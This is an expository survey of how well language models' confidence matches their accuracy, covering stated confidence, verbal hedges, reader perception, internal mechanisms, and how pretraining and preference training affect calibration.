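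Suppose two models are each right on 70% of a set of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 3% of the time, so 94% of their shared answers would be right. Now suppose they are wrong together on 20% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 70% of those. They then agree on the right answer 60% of the time and on a wrong one 14% of the time, so only 81% of their shared answers are right.

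## What does a model's stated confidence measure?

A stated "90%" is text like the rest of the reply, so its tokens have their own probabilities. A model might write "90%" with probability .6 and "80%" with probability .4, but neither .6 nor .4 is the chance that the answer is correct. Across samples, a model can also state confidence figures that cannot all be accurate if the question has only one right answer. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, describe models that give one answer with 100% confidence and, when sampled again, a different answer with 95%.

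Stated confidence is still attractive because it needs only a model that returns text, and because it concerns the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false claim in which every word fits the words around it. Such a sentence can have a high token probability, but asking the model for its confidence at least addresses whether the claim is true.

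### Ways of asking

Xiong and colleagues compared five prompts:

| Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Vanilla | give an answer and a confidence together |
| Chain of thought | reason step by step, then give both |
| Self-probing | judge a proposed answer in a separate session |
| Multi-step | give a confidence for each step of the reasoning |
| Top-K | give its K best guesses, each with a probability |

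The use of a separate session is based on an analogy with people, who often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. In the multi-step version, the tester multiplies the confidences of the steps. Five steps at 95% each give 77%, and ten give 60%, so the result depends on how many steps the model divides the problem into, just as a product of token probabilities depends on the number of tokens.

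Asking for several guesses, which should draw attention to alternatives, has had mixed results. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites an earlier test in which asking for four guesses instead of one lowered GPT-4's ECE on SciQ and TruthfulQA but raised it on TriviaQA. It also cites other work that found the guesses' probabilities often add up to more than 1. In Jhang's own experiments, models read a description of a scene and judged how likely an everyday statement about it was. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 model configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. The statements have no known correct probabilities, so this doesn't show that the more moderate estimates were better calibrated.

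The prompt can also define the scale. The one printed in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderate confidence and 100 as total certainty. A model that writes 70 may be choosing the description attached to 70 as much as estimating how often such answers are correct.

Whether the prompt asks for a number or for words can matter even more. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when the test measured abstention, and in 80% when it chose a number on a scale where 5 meant certain.

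In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave factual and mathematical questions to five small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and asked for confidence in three formats. The first was a whole number from 0 to 100, and the second was one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the answers similarly. The researchers set a minimum rank correlation of .60 before the test, but found only .13 between numbers and labels, .25 between labels and passing decisions, and −.07 between numbers and passing decisions.

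The low correlations partly reflect a lack of variation, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher. But the scoring rule exposes a contradiction that this cannot explain. With a probability *p* of being correct, answering has an expected score of

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

which is positive whenever *p* exceeds two thirds. A model that was really 90% sure should therefore always answer. After stating 90 or more, the models still passed 27% of the time. Small models may simply be bad at weighing points, but then neither format can be taken at face value as a report of one probability.

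### Turning phrases into numbers

To test the calibration of phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain", a tester has to assign each one a number. The numbers usually come from studies that ask people what probability a phrase conveys to them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several such studies. For "likely", one study reported a mean of .72. Another reported a range of .55 to .85 for the middle half of its participants, so the paper used the midpoint, .70. The paper also converted one study's 1-to-7 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. Its final table averages these values, giving more weight to prominent studies and common phrases where possible.

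Assigning one number to a word like "likely" ignores how much readers differ in what they take it to mean. If the answers a model calls "likely" are right 60% of the time, the model counts as overconfident by 12 percentage points under a table that sets "likely" at 72%, even though 60% is well within the range that the middle half of people had in mind. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the subject. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common.

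*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models convert probability phrases to numbers much as people do, but that their prior beliefs about the statement distort the result. The paper also notes that people agree well enough on five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", for doctors and intelligence analysts to use them as a standard scale. Such a scale can convey rough levels of confidence, but it is too coarse to show that a model is overconfident by five percentage points.

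Ghosh and colleagues originally set each confidence label's value to the accuracy of the answers that carried it, which would make any set of labels look calibrated. They corrected this mistake by using fixed values that didn't depend on the results.

A confidence stated as a number may be no more precise than one stated in words. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people treat multiples of five as approximations and may say 50 when they mean 47. A model trained on human text may use "90%" just as loosely.

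Testers can avoid conversion altogether by checking only whether stronger phrases go with higher accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) did this for claims that two models introduced with "as far as I know":

| Wording | Qwen: answers, accuracy | Llama: answers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626, 79.9% | 1,025, 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120, 41.7% | 484, 51.2% |
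| "not sure", "possibly" | 99, 28.3% | 237, 30.0% |
| none of these | 1,758, 58.7% | 712, 61.1% |

The phrases ranked the answers correctly for both models. However, Qwen used none of them in 67% of its answers, and a reader could learn little from their absence, because accuracy on those answers was in the middle of the range.

Commercial chatbots have also rarely hedged. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Ulmer and colleagues also examined five commercial models themselves and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Some models worded all their correct answers confidently and all their wrong answers hesitantly, while others tended to do the reverse.

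### How readers understand stated confidence

A calibrated phrase is useful only if readers draw the right conclusion from it. Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers measured a calibration gap, the difference between a model's own confidence and people's confidence in it, and a discrimination gap, the difference in how well models and people tell correct answers from wrong ones. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, the same research showed that longer explanations raised people's confidence whether or not the model was more accurate.

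*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested a remedy by matching the style of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, so that readers saw hesitant wording when that confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the model's. Readers can therefore use hedges when the wording is tied to an informative signal, such as the model's internal confidence.

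People also respond to less informative hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages from a model that was following instructions to place puzzle pieces, and judged whether it had placed a piece correctly. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the average rating for correct placements minus the average for wrong ones, so higher is better.

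| Messages | Apparent confidence | Perceived correctness | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| With a description | 85.7 | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| Model's own hedges | 56.6 | 61.5 | 8.8 |

The model's own hedges sounded as unsure as the other hedged messages, but they helped people much less to recognise mistakes. Only 42 people saw the model's own hedges, in a condition the researchers describe as exploratory, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

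Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 participants. Each saw a correct or incorrect chatbot response about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, another indicator of confidence or sources, or no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the response was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical responses whatever the indicator.

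Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, whose answers suggest one reason for the small effect. Some took a percentage to mean the probability that the response was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the response that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between these interpretations during a single interview. A developer who shows "85%" without an explanation therefore can't assume that users will read it as the probability that the response is correct, as a calibration test does.

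The interviewees also expected a low-confidence label to soften their disappointment when an answer proved wrong. The experiment doesn't support this, since the indicators no longer affected participants' opinions after they learned the truth. But it measured reactions to only one response, so it cannot show what happens to trust after months of use.

### Round numbers and tied scores

Early studies already showed models preferring a few round numbers. Xiong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, and found that most stated confidences were between 80% and 100% and usually multiples of five. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was far below the stated confidence in every band. Better prompts could greatly reduce ECE, but it remained difficult to tell right answers from wrong ones by their stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models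 might be imitating how people express confidence.

More recent models also state the same few confidence values repeatedly. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences in SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts, as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values across the whole set, and stated 95% for more than half of the sentences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern on other classification tasks, and the pattern remained in both models with reasoning switched on.

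Because the model states so few distinct confidence values, a user has few thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. A user who needed 98% accuracy had to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7% of answers and left an accuracy of 98.7%.

Tied values can also determine which method appears best. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared methods by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). This curve plots the accuracy of the answers kept against the share rejected, so it is the risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed. A larger area is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the user rejects every answer.

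Drawing the curve between two thresholds requires an assumption. Linear interpolation joins them with a straight line, which assumes that accuracy rises steadily between them. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its last value until the next threshold a user could choose. The two methods differ most when the signal carries no information. If a model states 95% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time, the curve has only two points, an accuracy of .70 with no answers rejected and 1 with all of them rejected. The area under the curve is .85 with linear interpolation and .70, the model's accuracy, with stepwise interpolation.

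Merdjanovska and colleagues found this effect in the averages for Qwen3-32B over four datasets:

| Method | Linear area (rank) | Stepwise area (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | .808 (1) | .683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | .758 (2) | .713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | .757 (3) | .731 (2) |
| Mean stated confidence over samples | .741 (4) | .734 (1) |
| Probability of the label's token | .723 (5) | .723 (3) |

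Sample agreement ranked first with linear interpolation but last with stepwise interpolation. Four samples allow only a few levels of agreement, so most of its linear area came from accuracy that no threshold could achieve. Random scores had a stepwise area of .652, which should be close to the average accuracy. A constant score would therefore have a linear area of about .83 and beat every method in the table, so Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to recommend stepwise interpolation.

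They also found a way to break the ties. When a model writes "95%", it gives some probability to other digits in each position. Their method replaces the written number with the average over all the digits:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units}=d)$$

If the tens digit is 9 with probability .7 and 8 with probability .3, and the units digit is 5 with probability .9 and 0 with probability .1, the formula gives 87 + 4.5 = 91.5. If the model also writes "95%" for a second answer, but with a probability of .95 for the 9, that answer scores higher. The formula approximates by treating the two digits as independent, because most interfaces don't return the probabilities of the units digit after a tens digit that the model didn't write.

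On SST-2, the number of distinct confidence values rose from eight to 630, and a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to reject only 28.1% of the answers. Over the four datasets, the stepwise area rose from .713 to .736, which is about what averaging over repeated samples achieves with four times the computation. But AUROC rose only from .661 to .670, and ECE fell only from .235 to .234. Weighting the digits mainly separates tied answers, without changing the general level of confidence. The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that return only text.

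### Calibration of current models

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, whose questions combine text and images. More confident answers were generally more accurate, but most models were overconfident, some much more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated on MMLU-Pro.

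All eight models in the MMMU-Pro test were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and its ECE was .108. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and here the two are almost equal, so nearly all of the model's calibration error was overconfidence. Accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5% across the models, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, the model with that gap answered at most about 40% of the questions correctly.

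These figures vary widely among models in use in 2026, and some strong models are overconfident too. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for the mathematical conjectures were 51 percentage points too high on average.

Stated confidence can also have a low ECE while poorly separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. After calibration, stated confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy. Its ECE was .033, against .068 for sample agreement. But its resolution was half that of sample agreement (.032 against .064), and its Brier score was worse.

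### How the model computes the number

Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations as well as the text it writes. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at every token. A mechanism called attention lets the calculations at each token use the activations of earlier tokens, but not later ones.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this one-way flow to find out when the confidence arises. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model might work out a rating only when it reaches the request, or it might already have one when the answer ends. The activation at the line break right after the answer can't contain information from the request, so if it affects the rating, the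 model must have computed something relevant to confidence before the request.

Their main experiments changed the activations and observed the effect:

1. They calculated the average difference between activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added it at the line break. This raised the stated confidence, and the opposite change lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final token before the rating, it was strongest later, in layers 30 to 35. One token after the line break, it did nothing.
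2. They hid the content of the answer by replacing its tokens' activations with averages, and confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring only the original activation at the line break brought back part of it.
3. They moved the line-break activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. A swap between two high-confidence questions had no such effect.
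4. They blocked attention between chosen tokens. Preventing the final token from using the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control. Preventing it from using the line break changed about 21%.

Together, these results are good evidence that a value close to the eventual rating exists before the request. The evidence for how that value reaches the rating is weaker, because the last effect appeared only with a very short prompt. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that in the longer prompt the information also passed through the hundred or more tokens in between. They found a similar role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and describe this as the main mechanism but not the only one.

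Kumaran and colleagues then asked what the value represents. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. They conclude that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question than token probabilities provide. But stated confidence was no better at predicting whether the answer was correct. Its AUROC was .71, compared with .75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

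Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push stated confidence up. They studied the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, measuring how strongly each favoured high numbers over low ones just before it wrote its confidence. For every wrong answer, they made a second prompt with the correct answer in its place. They then selected the cases where the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

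They compared the two prompts and traced the difference to a small part of each network, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers in these cases. Many of the same components appeared on all three question sets.

Changing the ten most important components also lowered confidence on complete question sets. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

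| Model and change | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | .492 | .430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, activations replaced by an average | .295 | .244 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, activations shifted by a moderate amount | .111 | .130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | .570 | .495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, activations replaced by an average | .018 | .161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, activations shifted by a moderate amount | .063 | .146 |

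The answers were already fixed, so only the confidence changed. For Llama, replacing the activations gave the lower ECE but the worse Brier score, which indicates that it also removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Part of the improvement in both models comes from lowering numbers that were far too high. The selection of cases also limits the result, because components that make a model prefer its own false answer to the truth may not explain overconfidence in general, although changing them did help on the full sets. Zhao and colleagues stress that they measured the tendency to state high confidence, not the model's actual uncertainty.

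### Self-assessment or learned phrasing

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the model evaluates its own answers. The model computes a confidence value without being asked for it, the value depends on the content of the answer, and moving the value to another question changes the confidence the model states there. Stated confidence also tends to be higher for correct answers, which couldn't happen if the model always wrote "95%".

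Learned phrasing could also explain the results of these experiments. A model could learn from human text that people usually sound certain when they answer questions about famous people and hesitant when they answer questions about obscure ones. That association would also depend on the answer and be present when the answer ends, before any request for a confidence level. It would predict correctness to some extent, because models know more about famous people. The experiments show where and when the confidence value arises, but not whether it reflects this model's own chance of being right.

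The written numbers fit the explanation that they come from learned habits better than the explanation that they report a value the model computed. They cluster on round values, and how they rank answers changes with the format of the request. But a model could do both, computing a partly informative value and then expressing it through learned habits that inflate and round it. Merdjanovska and colleagues' result supports this, since the digit probabilities contained information that the written number had lost. The weak correlations in Ghosh and colleagues' study came from models of at most 7 billion parameters, so a larger model may convert the value into words more consistently.

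A sharper test would compare models that know different things, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK). If stated confidence reflects self-assessment, a model should be less confident on questions that it gets wrong but another model gets right, even when the questions and answers sound equally familiar. P(IK) showed only a small effect of this kind, even though it is trained to predict whether the model knows the answer.

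### Reasoning before reporting

Podolak and Verma tested whether stated confidence improves when a model reasons first. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long chains of thought, on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. When the model tried to stop early, they added "Wait," and let it continue until it had used a fixed number of tokens. For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy from ten answers without reasoning, which took about as many tokens in total as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning. The table gives AUROC, with accuracy in brackets:

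| Questions | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, 200 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | .56 (39%) | .72 (55%) | .88 (37%) |
| Facts | .66 (51%) | .84 (53%) | .89 (47%) |
| Mathematics | .59 (27%) | .73 (56%) | .86 (25%) |

On factual questions, reasoning hardly changed accuracy but made stated confidence much more informative. On mathematics, stated confidence came close to semantic entropy only after about 3,500 tokens. However, the two methods were applied to different sets of answers, and reasoning produced many more correct ones. Semantic entropy's higher AUROC therefore doesn't make it the better choice for someone who also wants the right answer.

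These gains are in AUROC, which measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, though Podolak and Verma describe them as better calibration. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC reached .80 and accuracy reached 63%. Average confidence was about 95% for correct answers and 80% for wrong ones. Together, these figures imply an overall average confidence of roughly 89%, about 26 percentage points above accuracy. The model had become better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones but was still very overconfident.

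It is less clear why reasoning helps. A second model that saw only the chain of thought could reproduce similar confidence. In one example, DeepSeek was asked where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born. Its chain of thought included London as an alternative before returning to Cambridge, and the second model gave Cambridge a 90% probability and London 10%. Podolak and Verma infer that DeepSeek has no hidden measure of its uncertainty and has to explore alternatives in writing before it can report how uncertain it is.

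That conclusion goes further than their evidence. An AUROC of .66 on facts without reasoning is above chance, and Kumaran and colleagues obtained .71 from Gemma without reasoning and found a related value inside the model. A model that reports its confidence poorly may still contain better information internally, especially if it was trained to reason and suddenly has to answer at once. A chain of thought that mentions London could also result from internal uncertainty. The reader experiment shows that a reader can reconstruct the confidence from the text, but not that the text is its only source.

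More reasoning does not always improve a model's stated probabilities. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Kamath and colleagues in which eight reasoning models judged the probability of everyday causes and effects. The models gave fewer middling values than people did, and their answers did not differ significantly between high and low reasoning budgets. In Jhang's own test of two OpenAI models, reasoning made the probabilities better reflect whether new information strengthened or weakened a statement. But the first number token remained highly predictable, with an entropy below one bit, less than that of a coin toss.

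## Why are pretrained models often calibrated, and what does later training change?

A base model learns only to predict the next token of existing text. Nobody marks its answers right or wrong, yet the probabilities it gives to answers often match the rate at which those answers are correct. This is probably because the training loss penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low. Post-training uses other objectives, and calibration often gets worse.

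### What log loss rewards

For each token of the training text, the log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A token with a probability of .75 costs .29 nats, and one with a probability of .25 costs 1.39. Suppose the model cannot tell certain passages apart, and a share *q* of them continue with "Canberra" and the rest with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of *p*, its average loss is

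$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it punishes confident mistakes more heavily. A mistake never costs more than 1 on the Brier score, while log loss has no upper limit.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses a short calculation to show why training should remove miscalibration. Take the set *A* of all strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let $\hat p(A)$ be the total probability the model gives them and $p(A)$ their actual share of the text. Now multiply each of their probabilities by a factor *s* and rescale everything to sum to one. At *s* = 1, the loss changes at the rate

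$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}=\hat p(A)-p(A)$$

If the model gives these strings a total probability of .80 but they make up .70 of the text, a slightly smaller *s* lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make such a simple change should learn it, so training should leave little difference between that probability and the strings' actual share of the text. The calculation uses a single threshold, so it doesn't guarantee a low ECE.

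Both arguments concern how often something appears in text, not whether it is true. According to the same paper, this kind of calibration makes some errors unavoidable. A model cannot work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, if it has not learned them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

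Log loss applies most directly to multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. It is less clear why it should help with open questions, where a model can word the same answer in many ways and training never adds up the probabilities of those wordings. It also doesn't guarantee calibration on questions unlike the training text. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained models. Both were calibrated on data from the domain they had trained on. On harder data from other domains, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than the baselines'.

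### From tokens to answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why pretrained models are often calibrated on open-ended questions. They group a model's possible replies by answer and define its confidence as the probability of the most likely group, which sample agreement estimates.

Suppose that, on questions where the largest class has a probability of 70%, it is the correct answer only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording in the largest class by about .64 and rescaling, which reduces the class from .70 to .60. The wordings keep their relative probabilities within each class, so only the class totals affect the change in loss. The average saving per question is

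$$.6\ln\frac{.6}{.7}+.4\ln\frac{.4}{.3}\approx .023\text{ nats}$$

More generally, if the confidence is *c* and the accuracy is *a*, multiplying the class's probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$ changes the loss at the rate *c* − *a* when *ε* is zero. The loss has a single minimum as *ε* varies, so some adjustment can lower it exactly when *c* and *a* differ. A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss, a condition Nakkiran and colleagues call local loss optimality.

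This equivalence does not show that training produces a calibrated model. For that, training has to find the adjustments, and the model has to be able to carry them out one token at a time. The evidence for the steps differs:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss | Proved for any model, any grouping of answers and any set of questions |
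| Base models have already made the adjustments that are easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a similar but weaker claim |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit could compute it |

The last step explains where the theory should fail. To make a class of answers less likely, the model has to change the probability of its first token, before it has written the answer. If *w* is the factor applied to the class, each token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times

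$$1-g+wg$$

where *g* is the chance that the reply ends up in that class once the model has written the token. In the Australian example, the opening "It's" always leads to Canberra, so an adjustment that makes Canberra less likely must reduce "It's" as well. A model that couldn't tell where its openings led wouldn't know which of them to reduce.

The key condition is therefore that the model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers are correct. For example, a model that would answer Canberra three times in four and Sydney once in four only has to represent that split before it starts writing. Researchers can check whether a model meets this condition without labelled answers.

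The assumption that training makes all the easy improvements does not always hold, because image classifiers trained with log loss are sometimes very overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference from language models to when training stops. Language model developers monitor the loss on new text and stop before it rises, but image classifier developers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new images has begun to rise.

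### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they showed the model five solved examples and drew 50 samples at temperature 1. Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after a chain of thought. A program compared the final answers for most of the mathematics problems, and another language model grouped the factual answers.

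Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence. These included models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration usually improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of answer letters. On open questions, a small model with low accuracy can be calibrated if its answers vary enough that agreement among them is equally low.

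Base models that used a chain of thought on mathematics were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the correct answer and the other 20 are spread over several wrong ones. Agreement is .60, but if the most common answer is correct on almost every such problem, its accuracy is close to 1. The underconfidence applies only to the most common answer, because a single reply to the same problem would still be wrong 40% of the time.

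The theory allows for this result, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer beforehand. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition more directly on GSM8K, using five Qwen2.5 base models and all three styles of reply. They trained a small set of added weights to reproduce the model's usual distribution of final answers straight from the question. The harder this distribution was to learn, the worse the model's calibration tended to be.

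Most of the poorly calibrated cases in that test used a chain of thought, so the correlation partly repeats the comparison between styles. One case provides separate evidence, because the smallest model also had trouble predicting its answers and was poorly calibrated when it replied in full sentences without a chain of thought.

The results depend on the questions and the sampling settings. A lower temperature would raise agreement without changing most majority answers, so a model calibrated at temperature 1 would become overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, because its questions about misconceptions are not typical of the training text. But Kadavath and colleagues found that the letter probabilities of large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA. Models that meet the theory's conditions should be calibrated, but models that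 don't meet them can be calibrated too.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that models of the time had poorly calibrated probabilities even in simple settings involving numbers. The theory also doesn't cover stated confidence, because log loss rewards a base model for writing "95%" wherever the training text would.

### Before and after post-training

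The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, a pair of reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training. They use part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and include the probabilities of all four options, not just the one the model chose. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, and post-training made the match much worse. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, so a model can become more truthful while becoming less calibrated.

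Later comparisons found the same pattern in other models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1. Adding the chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's, raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by 2.7. Most of the increase in ECE therefore came from instruction tuning, but some came from the format in which people normally use these models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user supplies it.

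Post-training can also make answers depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. Combining answers over several wordings barely improved the base model's calibration, which suggests it was already well calibrated on each wording. Rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's.

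None of these comparisons shows which stage of post-training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B:

| Version | Training after the base stage | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | good |
| Supervised | imitation of example replies, using log loss | better than the preference-trained version |
| Preference-trained | the same, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) | clearly worse |

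DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the one people preferred more likely than the other. The comparison fits the theory, which predicts calibration only for training with log loss or another proper score. But it covers only one model family, and the DPO stage changed the training data as well as the objective. Results across the full set of evaluations are less uniform. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident, but with a chain of thought they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics.

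### How reward concentrates probability

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the two kinds of training objective. Supervised training maximises the log-probability of given replies:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own reply and maximises the expected reward:

$$\max_\theta \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\text{reward}(x,\hat y)\right]$$

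The difference is clearest when the model can't be sure of the answer. Suppose that on a group of questions it cannot tell apart, answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. If the model answers A with probability *p*, its expected reward is

$$.6p+.4(1-p)=.4+.2p$$

which keeps rising until *p* is 1:

| Probability of A | Expected reward | Expected log loss | Accuracy of the most common answer |
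|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | .520 | .67 | .60 |
| .75 | .550 | .73 | .60 |
| .90 | .580 | .98 | .60 |
| .99 | .598 | 1.85 | .60 |

If answer A is correct 60% of the time, log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of .60, which is calibrated, but reward is highest when the model always answers A. Training on reward therefore moves both token probability and sample agreement towards 1, even though A is still wrong 40% of the time. Single replies become slightly more accurate because the model stops choosing the less likely answer, but its most common answer is no more accurate than before.

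Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model, which reduces the concentration of probability on one answer but doesn't prevent it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that training starts from the base model and is constrained to stay close to it so that the model's language doesn't drift. With the usual penalty of strength *β*, the best policy multiplies the base model's odds of A over B by $e^{.2/\beta}$. The odds here start at 1.5, so a penalty of .2 raises the probability of A from .60 to about .80, and a penalty of .05 raises it to about .99.

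Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched them would give the first reply 70% of the two replies' combined probability. In practice, training often pushes that figure well above 70%, which Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is correct. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs of 14% to 20%.

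*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) found errors of similar size. It measured an ECE of 21% for GPT-4o, and 25% on medical exam questions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised training and DPO.

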